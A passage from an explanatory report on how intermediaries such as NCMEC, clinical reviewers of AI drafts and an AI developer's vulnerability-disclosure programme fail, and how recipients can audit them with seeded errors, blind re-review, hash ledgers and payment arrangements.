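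The law also encourages companies to report too much. A large company that knowingly fails to report can face a fine of up to $1 million, while a mistaken report usually costs it nothing. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed the federal reporting law for the company's over-reporting (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). This incentive explains why a company would report doubtful cases, but not why it would omit a user's location or skip human review.

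NCMEC has little power to make companies improve their reports. It can notify them and publish the names of those whose reports consistently lack information. When it raised the problem of irrelevant reports with TikTok, the company replied that it had other priorities and could not say when it would fix the problem. TikTok changed its reporting only after the Senate committee wrote to it.

Fining companies for false reports could backfire because, as Souras points out, the law does not require companies to look for abuse. A company worried about fines could scan less, and NCMEC would lose real reports along with the false ones. A safer rule would require certain details in every report, such as whether a person has viewed the file and, if the company has it, the user's last known location. Companies would then have to do more of the work they now leave to police, without being punished for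 reporting files they were honestly unsure about.

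## How intermediaries fail and how to detect it

According to Meta, the coding error at NCMEC sent less serious reports straight to police for up to four months before Meta found it. An intermediary's failures are easy to overlook because the source may not see what reaches the recipient, and the recipient does not see what the intermediary discarded or how closely anyone read the rest.

### Approving without reading

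A reviewer who has approved a hundred sound drafts in a row has learned that checking rarely finds anything. This encourages *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages to answer. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the replies contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the flawed replies. At least 13 physicians missed each flawed reply, and only one physician fixed all four. 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy. The researchers looked at edits, so the results do not show whether physicians who left an error uncorrected had skipped over the draft or had read and believed it.

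Wrong advice can also mislead doctors while they are working through a case. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and then diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions, a gap of 14 points after adjustment (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). If the errors lowered scores only in the three affected cases, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether the physicians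 would have done better alone.

Experience helps people somewhat in resisting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

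Other studies found much less harm. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI help corrected 9.1% of pathologists' 5,264 readings and made 0.6% worse. The model was wrong in 120 readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted its error, which made the reading worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 AI-assisted estimates of whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 38 of them (7%), the experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the advice was right, so it understates how often wrong advice persuaded the experts. They also corrected only 29 of their own mistakes, so following the AI did slightly more harm than good in this study.

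Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that doctors' notes from visits with and without a chatbot's help were nearly indistinguishable. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how often they would have caught a mistake.

The usual signs that reviewers are approving items without reading them are very short review times and a rising share of items that pass unchanged. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how often physicians leave notes untouched and how often they heavily rewrite them. A change in either rate could mean that reviewers have become less careful or that the software has changed, so someone has to read a sample to find out which.

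### Missing errors because they are rare

Careful reviewers also miss problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in the breast screening service of an American hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

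The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference. But laboratory experiments show the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they had found one, although they were no worse at telling targets from everything else. This shift was not significantly smaller among professionals than among novices. Shifts tended to be larger in small studies, so the average may be inflated.

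There are exceptions, such as *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no increase in misses for rare abnormalities, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Nearly all of this research concerns images. Reviewers may also be more likely to miss rare errors in text, such as a wrong dose in a note or a false step in a vulnerability report, but that is an inference.

A more accurate AI system could therefore make its reviewers less likely to catch each remaining error, though fewer errors would usually get through overall. At the miss rates from the mammography study, reviewers checking 10,000 items would miss 600 errors if half the items were faulty and 30 if 1% were. A manager who assumed that reviewers still missed only 12% of errors would expect 12 to get through in the second case, not 30.

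The number of errors reviewers report is a poor sign of whether they have stopped noticing errors, because it also falls when the source makes fewer. Placing known errors among the real items can show which has happened.

### Rejecting true items

When most incoming material is junk, a real finding is the rare target, and the same reluctance can lead a reviewer to throw it away. At curl in mid-2025, only about one report in 20 was real. Reviewers may also raise their standards after a run of false reports, as the Node.js triager did.

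In an experiment with doctors, rejecting good AI advice caused more wrong answers than accepting bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. It could have risen further, but physicians did not adopt the right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The two rates are almost the same, about 36% and 35%, but physicians had more chances to reject good advice because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong.

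Wrongful rejections are sometimes discovered when somebody else reports a flaw that the intermediary had dismissed, or when a person who was denied legal help returns with a court judgment against them. A coordinator can look for such cases by comparing new reports with those it has rejected.

### Delay and lost context

An intermediary adds its own queue, which the recipient usually can't see. The libexpat flaw, for example, took about two months to reach the maintainer.

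Unneeded material lengthens the queue. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed how 75 health workers in New York used AI-drafted replies. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and the staff used 19.4% of the drafts. They evidently did not accept everything the software wrote, but they still had drafts to look at and discard.

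To find delays, an intermediary can record when each item arrives, when someone first opens it and when it leaves. The age of the oldest waiting item is more informative than the average time for completed items, because that average leaves out everything still waiting.

Context can disappear when someone shortens a report or moves it between systems. At NCMEC, the coding error erased the distinction between less serious conversations and reports that needed action. In other cases, the context is missing from the start. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations in which AI drafts often missed clinical context. A reviewer who only polished the wording of those drafts would not have added what was missing.

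Recipients' questions are a good sign that context is missing. If maintainers keep asking for the software version, or police keep asking for the location, the intermediary can check whether the source supplied it. If it did, the intermediary is dropping the information. If not, the source's form needs a field for it.

### Deciding for the recipient

An intermediary must judge items to sort them, but it may begin to assume the recipient shares its standard. NCMEC, for instance, classes most reports as containing enough information for police to act on, yet investigators in New Mexico closed many of Meta's reports because they lacked information.

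This does little harm if the recipient can see the evidence and change the decision, as Pipping did when he lowered the severity of the libexpat flaw. It does more harm when a label determines which items the recipient sees first, or at all. If an intake reviewer at a legal aid office turns away cases that look weak, the reviewer is in effect setting the office's priorities.

An intermediary's failures can show up in its *reversal rate*, the share of passed items that the recipient rejects, downgrades or sends elsewhere. If curl's maintainers keep reclassifying "vulnerabilities" as ordinary bugs, the coordinator is probably using a different definition of a vulnerability and can adopt theirs. A reversal rate near zero may simply mean that the recipient has stopped checking.

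### Taking the blame

When an error gets through, people tend to blame whoever last looked at it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the person protects the technological system, even though they had limited control over it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information, a problem other people could have prevented.

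A scribe with five minutes for a comparison that takes 15 is in a similar position. Whoever set the quota made some of the errors inevitable, even though the scribe's name is on the note.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI can increase the blame placed on radiologists who miss an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged such radiologists. In a case about a brain bleed, 56% sided against the radiologist when the story did not mention AI, nearly three-quarters did when AI had found the bleed, and half did when AI had missed it too. That last figure fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan.

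The same research group then varied how the radiologist worked, randomly giving each of 282 participants one of two versions of a case. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's warning already visible, nearly 75% of those given that version thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the warning, 53% thought so, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The cases were invented and the participants did not sit through a trial, but the results still give reviewers a reason to agree with the AI whenever it flags something. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

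An organisation can detect this failure before anything goes wrong by comparing the time it allows for each item with the time a careful check takes. It can measure how long a careful check takes by having a few reviewers work through a sample without a quota.

### Five ways to audit an intermediary

No single measurement covers all these failures, so an audit needs several.

| Check | What to do | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
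|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Place known mistakes among real items | How often reviewers catch mistakes of that kind | How often they catch kinds nobody thought to plant |
| Second blind review | Have another person judge a random sample without seeing the first verdict | Careless or inconsistent decisions | Errors that both people miss |
| Review of rejected items | Recheck a random sample of what the intermediary discarded | Real items lost | Errors among the items it passed on |
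| Time per item | Compare review times with the length and difficulty of the items | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the item | Whether a slow reviewer was paying attention |
| Reversal rate | Record what the recipient rejects or changes, and why | Differences in standards, and false items passed on | Anything the recipient never saw or wrongly accepted |

Seeded errors need careful handling because one could end up in a real patient's record. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and blocked them from official interpretation. They revealed that a case was a test only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine version used in airports. Software projects a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and immediately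 tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

A second blind review also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a sample and the other finds 36, including 30 that the first also found. The first reviewer caught 30 of the second's 36, or 83%. If the two work independently, the first also caught about 83% of all the errors, so the sample contains about 40 ÷ 0.83 = 48. Together they found 46, so both missed about two. In practice they probably missed more, because an error that is hard for one person to find tends to be hard for the other. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which a second searcher often missed the same targets as the first.

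Rechecking a sample of rejected findings can be fairly quick. Anthropic's outside firms had rejected 367 findings by November 2026. At three hours each, rechecking a random 60 would take 180 hours. If none of the 60 were real, the firms could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of all the rejects were real, or at most 18 lost flaws. This estimate would not apply to the candidates that no firm had reviewed.

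Review times are the easiest figures to collect, but they are also easy to misread. In one of Chen and Howe's experiments, volunteers looked for a faint letter in noisy images. When the researchers had added many extra targets, volunteers took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there, compared with 13.5 seconds otherwise, but there was no convincing evidence that the slower searches distinguished targets from non-targets any better. Setting a goal for minutes per note could likewise lead reviewers to leave the note open while they do something else.

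### What 20 seeded errors can show

If a reviewer catches 17 of 20 seeded errors, or 85%, the 95% interval for the reviewer's true catch rate is wide, from about 64% to 95%, because there are so few seeds.

Suppose the reviewer handles 10,000 notes, 500 of which contain a serious error. At a detection rate of 85%, the reviewer would miss 75 errors. At the ends of the interval, the reviewer would miss about 26 or about 180. A clinic might accept 26 missed errors but stop using the software at 180, so the test has not settled the question it was meant to answer.

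With 200 seeds and the same 85% result, the interval would narrow to about 79% to 89%, and between 54 and 103 errors would get through undetected. More seeds also make it possible to compare types of error. If 20 seeds are split evenly between allergies, doses, examination findings and omissions, there are only five of each, and a person who catches four of five could have almost any level of skill.

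If each of the 200 seeded errors is placed in its own extra note, the share of notes with an error rises from 5% to about 7%, which may make the reviewer more alert than usual. A clinic can limit this effect by spreading the seeds over a longer period or by pooling the results of several reviewers. Pooling gives a better estimate for the team but can hide one person who catches very little.

The interval also accounts only for chance, and assumes that seeds are as hard to spot as real errors. Seeds may be easier to spot, because people who plant errors tend to choose clear ones so that nobody can dispute the score, and because it is simpler to insert a wrong drug than to devise an omission that a reviewer ought to notice. Seeds may also share a style that reviewers learn to recognise. If the reviewer catches 85% of the seeds but only 60% of the real errors, 200 errors will pass, which is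 outside the calculated range. Auditors can reduce this problem by reusing real errors that an earlier reviewer missed, as Evans and colleagues did with some of the cancers in their study.

### Remedies and their evidence

*Workload limits* are necessary when the quota leaves no time to read. Once reviewers have enough time to read, more time may help less than expected. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave in to wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. Becker and colleagues report that forcing people to wait before responding does not eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets. A limit on notes per hour may therefore reduce skimming and large mistakes without doing much to help reviewers catch rare errors.

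*Rotation* between tasks has less evidence behind it. The closest is an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which Chen and Howe summarise. Volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of bags, of which only 2% contained a target. At intervals, they also searched blocks of 40 images, half of which contained one, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, though they raised more false alarms. The effect of such a block wears off within a few dozen items. Rotating reviewers through a queue with many errors might work the same way, but their turns would need to be short and frequent. A weekly change of desk would probably be too slow.

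Seeding can improve vigilance as well as measure it. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students found 75.6% of rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra ones with feedback, up from 68.0%. But in another, with two kinds of target, seeding only one kind did not help people find the other. So seeding only wrong doses may not help people notice missing allergies. Chen and Howe compared heavy seeding with having two people read every image, at equal workload. Seeding produced more correct detections and more false alarms, with no clear overall gain, and they decided against recommending a clinical trial. Feedback on ordinary items can make people more reluctant to report rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found this effect when people learned the result of every decision, presumably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there.

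*Showing evidence beside the draft* makes checking easier. This should help, because people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify (*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*), but the results are mixed. In the dermatology study, physicians who were wrong adopted the AI's correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But when the AI was wrong, physicians who were right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, and in only eight of 23 if one did. These groups are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the AI, so the cases may have differed in other ways. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations also failed to remove the harm from biased AI advice.

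A reviewer who sees only the passages the AI chose to support its draft can't tell what the draft left out. For notes, it is probably safer to give the reviewer the full transcript, with each statement in the draft linked to its source, and to ask them to look for a few specific facts before reading the draft. This takes longer, and the experiments described here did not test it.

The *power to refuse a batch* lets reviewers act when the material is too poor to repair one item at a time. A hypothetical rule is to check 50 random items from each batch and return the batch if three or more have serious errors. If the checks are accurate, this would return about 89% of batches with a 10% error rate and about 8% of those with a 2% rate. No experimental evidence shows whether such a rule improves the final output, but it would address the mismatch Elish describes, because reviewers who can return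 a batch have some control over the errors they must answer for. The rule works only if returning a batch doesn't count against the reviewer's quota.

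## Earning trust and letting others check it

Audits can show how well an intermediary works, but volunteer maintainers and small clinics rarely have the time or access to run them. They have to decide from what they can see how far to rely on an intermediary. They may trust a well-known intermediary whose work is poor, or ignore a careful one they have never heard of. More trust is therefore an improvement only if the intermediary is competent and honest enough to deserve it.

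### What a recipient can observe

*Past accuracy* is the most obvious sign that a source can be trusted, as long as recipients judge it by their own standards. But a short record is weak evidence. After 20 correct items in a row, a recipient can be about 95% confident only that the true accuracy rate is above 86%, and less confident if the source has changed its model in the meantime.

*Honest severity ratings* are another sign that an intermediary can be trusted, since a recipient can't use the ratings if nearly everything is marked urgent. The recipient can check them by counting how many it lowers and how many it raises. A careful intermediary will still make mistakes, but some ratings should be too low as well as too high.

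Corrections are a good sign when they make the intermediary look worse. In November, for example, Anthropic corrected its totals for duplicates, which made its programme look smaller, though it also meant that the earlier totals were too high. An intermediary that has handled hundreds of items without correcting any has more likely stopped looking for mistakes than made none.

Answers to questions show whether anyone understands the item. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers about AI-written pull requests. When a contributor was new, reviewers gave more weight to the person's participation in the current review than to their profile alone. About 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 65% said they put off reviewing changes with vague or generic descriptions. These findings are self-reported and may differ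 from what reviewers actually do.

Some maintainers also ask contributors to show their work. The team behind OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, likes to see screenshots of tests and the contributor's conversation with the AI agent, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). But AI can produce many such signs. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) warns that if projects use AI tools to judge how engaged a contributor is, people may be able to fake engagement as easily as they generate code. A specific question about the project is probably harder to fake than a polished description, at least for now.

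*Help with repair* takes the intermediary time, so it is stronger evidence of trustworthiness than a promise. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to include a draft patch when its tools produce one, label its origin and help the maintainer finish it. Anthropic also says there that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding it reports. Most of its reports, however, have gone out without being checked by an outside firm. Anthropic's staff may have reviewed some of these, but the company does not publish how many.

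*Willingness to stop* is the easiest sign to test. A maintainer can ask an intermediary to pause for two weeks, except for reports of flaws that attackers are already using. An intermediary that keeps sending others probably cares more about its own totals than about the project.

### How a hash ledger works

In security, the evidence for these signs often has to stay secret until somebody fixes the flaw. Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release the details. Anthropic's ledger of *hash commitments* partly addresses this. The company can publish a hash, or fingerprint, of a finding first and release the text later, and anyone can then check that the two match.

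A toy version counts A as 1, B as 2 and so on, with each digit counting as itself. It starts from zero and, for each character in turn, multiplies the total by seven, adds the character's value and keeps the last three digits.

1. A researcher finds a bug on line 42 and writes "BUG 42". The running totals are 2, 35, 252, 768 and 378, so the fingerprint is 378.
2. The researcher publishes 378 and nothing else. Attackers learn that a finding exists but not where the bug is.
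3. The researcher privately tells the maintainer, who fixes the bug.
4. The researcher publishes "BUG 42". Anyone can repeat the calculation and get 378. If the researcher had changed the text to "BUG 52", the result would be 385, and the change would be obvious.

This toy fingerprint is easy to cheat, because "BUG 39" also gives 378. Anthropic uses a standard method, SHA-3-512, which has about 10^154 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same one. Fingerprinting a very short text would still be unsafe, because an attacker could calculate the fingerprints of thousands of likely bugs and look for a match. Anthropic (2026) instead calculates each fingerprint from a long document containing the bug's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings so far and a separate fingerprint of the file that demonstrates the flaw. After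 the disclosure window closes, readers can normally download this document and check it against the ledger.

A match proves that the document has not changed since the hash was calculated, so checking for one can expose some kinds of dishonesty. For example, Anthropic could not lower an embarrassing severity rating without breaking the match. If an outside firm later revises its rating, Anthropic shows the new rating next to the original.

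The hash does not prove when Anthropic wrote the document. In May, Anthropic said the ledger could prove a finding's commitment date. It now says these dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. To prove that a document existed by a certain date, someone outside the company needs a copy of the hash from that date. On 23 May 2026 Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, told a public mailing list that Anthropic had up to 1,611 entries in its ledger. A saved copy of the whole ledger could date particular findings, but Coopersmith did not copy the hashes, so his message is useful only as outside evidence of the ledger's size.

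The hash also does not show that the finding is correct or useful. A document that misidentifies the faulty block of memory, as the libexpat report apparently did, still matches its hash. A match also does not show that the ledger is complete. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, noticed in June that it lacked CVE-2026-4747, the one catalogued flaw Anthropic had named when it announced the programme. Anthropic has since added it to its public list. A source could also commit to many findings and withdraw the bad ones before anyone reads them. Anthropic never removes a hash, so outsiders can count the withdrawals, but they cannot see the text of a finding withdrawn before publication.

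### VulnCheck's audit of the ledger

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, the security company that estimated how long Anthropic's backlog would take to clear. In September 2026 he went through the ledger again and found three main problems.

The most important thing to check is severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore gave one of those two ratings to at most 56% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical.

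Garrity did not report how many findings had both ratings. If both percentages come from the same findings, there were at least 117. With 117 findings, chance alone could move the maintainers' figure by about nine points either way, far too little to explain the gap. But the findings are not typical of everything Claude has found, because maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory. The comparison therefore leaves out nearly all of the 26,153 candidates Anthropic had at the time.

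Other comparisons give different results:

| Who rated the findings besides Claude | Findings | High or critical, by Claude | High or critical, by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firms or Anthropic staff, May | 1,587 | 100% | 69% |
| Independent scorers and maintainers | 27 | 85% | 63% |
| Maintainers, in VulnCheck's September audit | At least 117 | 91.5% | 51.3% |
| Outside firms, November | 1,868 | 77% | 76% |

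The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* and cover only real findings that Claude had rated high or critical. The 27 flaws are from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Claude rated eight of them critical, while the other raters agreed on only one critical flaw among the 27.

In the November figures, the firms gave a high or critical rating to 96% of the findings that Claude had rated that way, up from 69% in May. Claude may have improved, but the November comparison covers only findings on the ledger, meaning those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Since the company gives priority to serious flaws, many findings that the firms downgraded may never have reached the ledger.

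Anthropic points out that Claude rates a finding before any maintainer has commented, and that projects often have their own severity rules. Garrity suspects the model makes a generic judgment because nobody with the right expertise has told it how to rate severity. Both explanations could be true, and in either case a maintainer should treat a "critical" rating as a guess until someone who knows the project has checked it.

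Garrity also found 18 flaws that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 are among the 202 findings then listed as fixed, they make up 9% of the fixes. Some may just have the wrong patch date, since Anthropic now has a procedure for marking dates it published incorrectly. Maintainers probably spent some time on the rest, because somebody had to read each report and recognise the old bug.

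Finally, the published totals did not agree. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger had only 202. Anthropic's list of CVE entries had 70 items while the main ledger had 82, and its list of GitHub advisories had 49 while the ledger had 77. Anthropic keeps details secret for a while after a patch, which may explain part of the gap in patched findings. The differences between the lists and the ledger are harder to explain. Garrity wondered whether AI had helped compile the ledger without enough human review.

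One of Garrity's inferences is weak. He saw reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). But Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits the document, which changes its hash, so a withdrawal is not necessarily a false alarm. Fixes also take time, so a finding that hasn't been fixed may still be real.

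VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, and Garrity's article ends by inviting readers to a demonstration. Companies that distrust an AI developer's severity ratings are more likely to buy such a product. This could affect which problems VulnCheck emphasises, but other people can repeat the counts. They would need to do so to get current figures, because the ledger has grown from 2,736 entries to 7,349 since the audit. Anthropic also leaves its corrections visible, for example by striking through a wrong advisory number instead of deleting it.

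### Who pays the intermediary

Checking an intermediary for conflicts of interest is harder than checking its ledger, because it can slant its judgments without writing anything false. The source, the recipient or a third party can pay the intermediary, and each arrangement creates a different temptation.

When the source pays the intermediary, the cost falls on the organisation that creates the extra work and could reduce it. Fragile institutions get the help for free, and libexpat could hardly have hired Trail of Bits itself. But the intermediary wants another contract and the source wants to publish a high share of confirmed findings, so both have a reason to let weak findings through. There is no direct evidence that the firms Anthropic pays have confirmed weak findings to please it. In the November comparison, they lowered Claude's severity rating 169 times and raised it 56 times, so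 they are at least willing to disagree. But Anthropic still chooses which findings they review.

If the recipient pays, the intermediary has good reason to learn the recipient's standards and avoid wasting its time. Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026) describes how the firm helped Zoom, the video-call company, with a surge of reports in 2020 and cut its caseload by 37% within weeks. The figure comes from the firm, which sells this service. A caseload can also shrink because the intermediary rejects more reports, and this is the main temptation when the recipient pays. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes a case in which triage staff closed reports of leaked private keys because the finder had not proved that the keys could be exploited, even though proving it would have meant attacking somebody's system.

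Funding from a third party can protect an intermediary from being fired by a side that dislikes its verdict, and one fund can serve many institutions that could not pay alone. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, whose funding partners include Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe, offers maintainers security training and contacts. A similar fund could pay for triage. However, donors may care most about the software they use, and institutions that don't pay for an intermediary have little power to improve its service if it is poor.

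The best evidence on payment comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Under the usual system, factories often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors did not take them. In 29% of cases, the auditor reported a reading within the legal limit when the true level was above it.

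The researchers randomly chose half of the factories, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Another agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Some auditors audited factories in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

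The researchers introduced all these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much the central fund would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Checking a pollution reading with an instrument is also easier than having an expert judge how severe a software flaw is. Still, AI companies could copy the arrangement by paying into a fund run by a separate body. That body would assign findings to firms at random, pay the same fee whatever the verdict, and have someone else recheck a sample. Rechecking 20% of the 6,376 findings that Anthropic's firms have reviewed would take about 3,800 hours at three hours each, or roughly a year's work for two people. The sample should include rejected findings, since a firm paid a flat fee could save time by rejecting difficult ones.

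### Reputation scores and vouching

Most people who report flaws have no contract with anyone, so recipients often judge them by reputation. Between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, the Node.js security team received more than 30 reports, many of them poor, and decided it could not handle that many. The project's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that reporters now need a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. At first, new researchers without a score could still submit a few reports. Since 19 February, they have had to contact the team through Slack instead.

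A good score may also earn a reporter more lenient treatment. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, found 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs and the worse one in 66. In the other 38, the two reporters had equal reputations.

This is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems. HackerOne raises a reporter's reputation when a company accepts a report, so acceptance may have caused some of the difference in reputation. Similar reports can also deserve different decisions. In the researchers' example, two people reported the same weakness on two organisations' websites, and it may have mattered on only one of them.

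People can also game reputation. OpenClaw gave contributors badges based on how many of their changes the project had accepted, and some people copied others' pull requests to earn badges. The maintainers then had to work out which version was the original.

Vouching replaces the score with a person's judgment. Mitchell Hashimoto's tool Vouch blocks contributions from anyone a trusted project member has not vouched for (Willison, 2026). Members can also "denounce" people who behave badly. Each project decides who may vouch and what the consequences are, according to the tool's description on Ecosyste.ms. Copying pull requests would not be enough to get someone past such a system, but newcomers have to get to know someone before they can show what they can do. No study seems to have measured how many good contributors vouching keeps out.

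Oyama and colleagues modeled mathematically what happens when platforms make reporting harder. Immunefi, for example, limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned their first payment, and Cantina requires a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam. These rules burden researchers but not attackers, who never file reports. In the model, tougher rules shrink the pool of expert researchers from about 26 to nine. If reading reports costs the software company nothing, its total costs rise by 9%, because attackers find more of the flaws first. This increase shrinks as reading becomes more expensive, and once reading is expensive enough, the rules save the company money.

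That point is higher for companies with more to lose from an attack, so tough entry rules suit them least. In the main version of the model, a company that can freely adjust its rewards never benefits from the rules, because it can reduce the number of reports by paying less. The model assumes that the number of reports rises with researchers' effort. It does not directly represent the flood of careless AI-written reports that led many platforms to introduce the rules.

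Newcomers already seem to be doing worse. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects in which the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' changes was about 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Stricter treatment of newcomers may be part of the reason, but the rate would also fall if their contributions got worse.

*You can contribute if you* (2026) found that only 17 of the AI policies it examined, or 8%, had separate rules for new and regular contributors. Five projects let maintainers exempt people they trust from the rules on AI. Six, including Firefox, reserve easy tasks for newcomers. The programming language Zig bans AI-written contributions from everyone, partly because its maintainers put effort into reviewing a person's first change in the hope of gaining a future colleague, and they can learn little from AI-written code about whether that person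 will become one.

Like these newcomers, a new disclosure coordinator or scribe service cannot build a track record until someone accepts its work. A small trial lets it start one without taking much of the recipient's time. For example, a project could let an unknown coordinator submit three reports and raise the limit if they are good.

### A checklist for recipients

The cut-offs below are suggestions, and no study has tested them. If the results fall between the two columns, the recipient can ask for another small batch before deciding. A recipient that cannot drop its intermediary, as police cannot drop NCMEC, can still use the answers to ask for specific changes.

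| What to check | Accept the intermediary if | Drop it if |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and for what | It explains the arrangement and lets someone recheck a sample of rejected items | It won't say who pays |
| The first ten items | The recipient would have wanted to see at least eight | Fewer than half were worth reading, and the next ten are no better |
| Severity ratings | Its mistakes go in both directions | It still calls nearly everything urgent after the recipient has explained its standard |
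| A follow-up question | A named person answers it with relevant facts | Nobody replies, or the reply only repeats the report |
| A mistake | It corrects the record and tells everyone who received the item | It hides the mistake or deletes the record |
| A request to pause | It stops until the agreed date, except for emergencies | It keeps sending routine items |

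## Whether the role can grow with the volume

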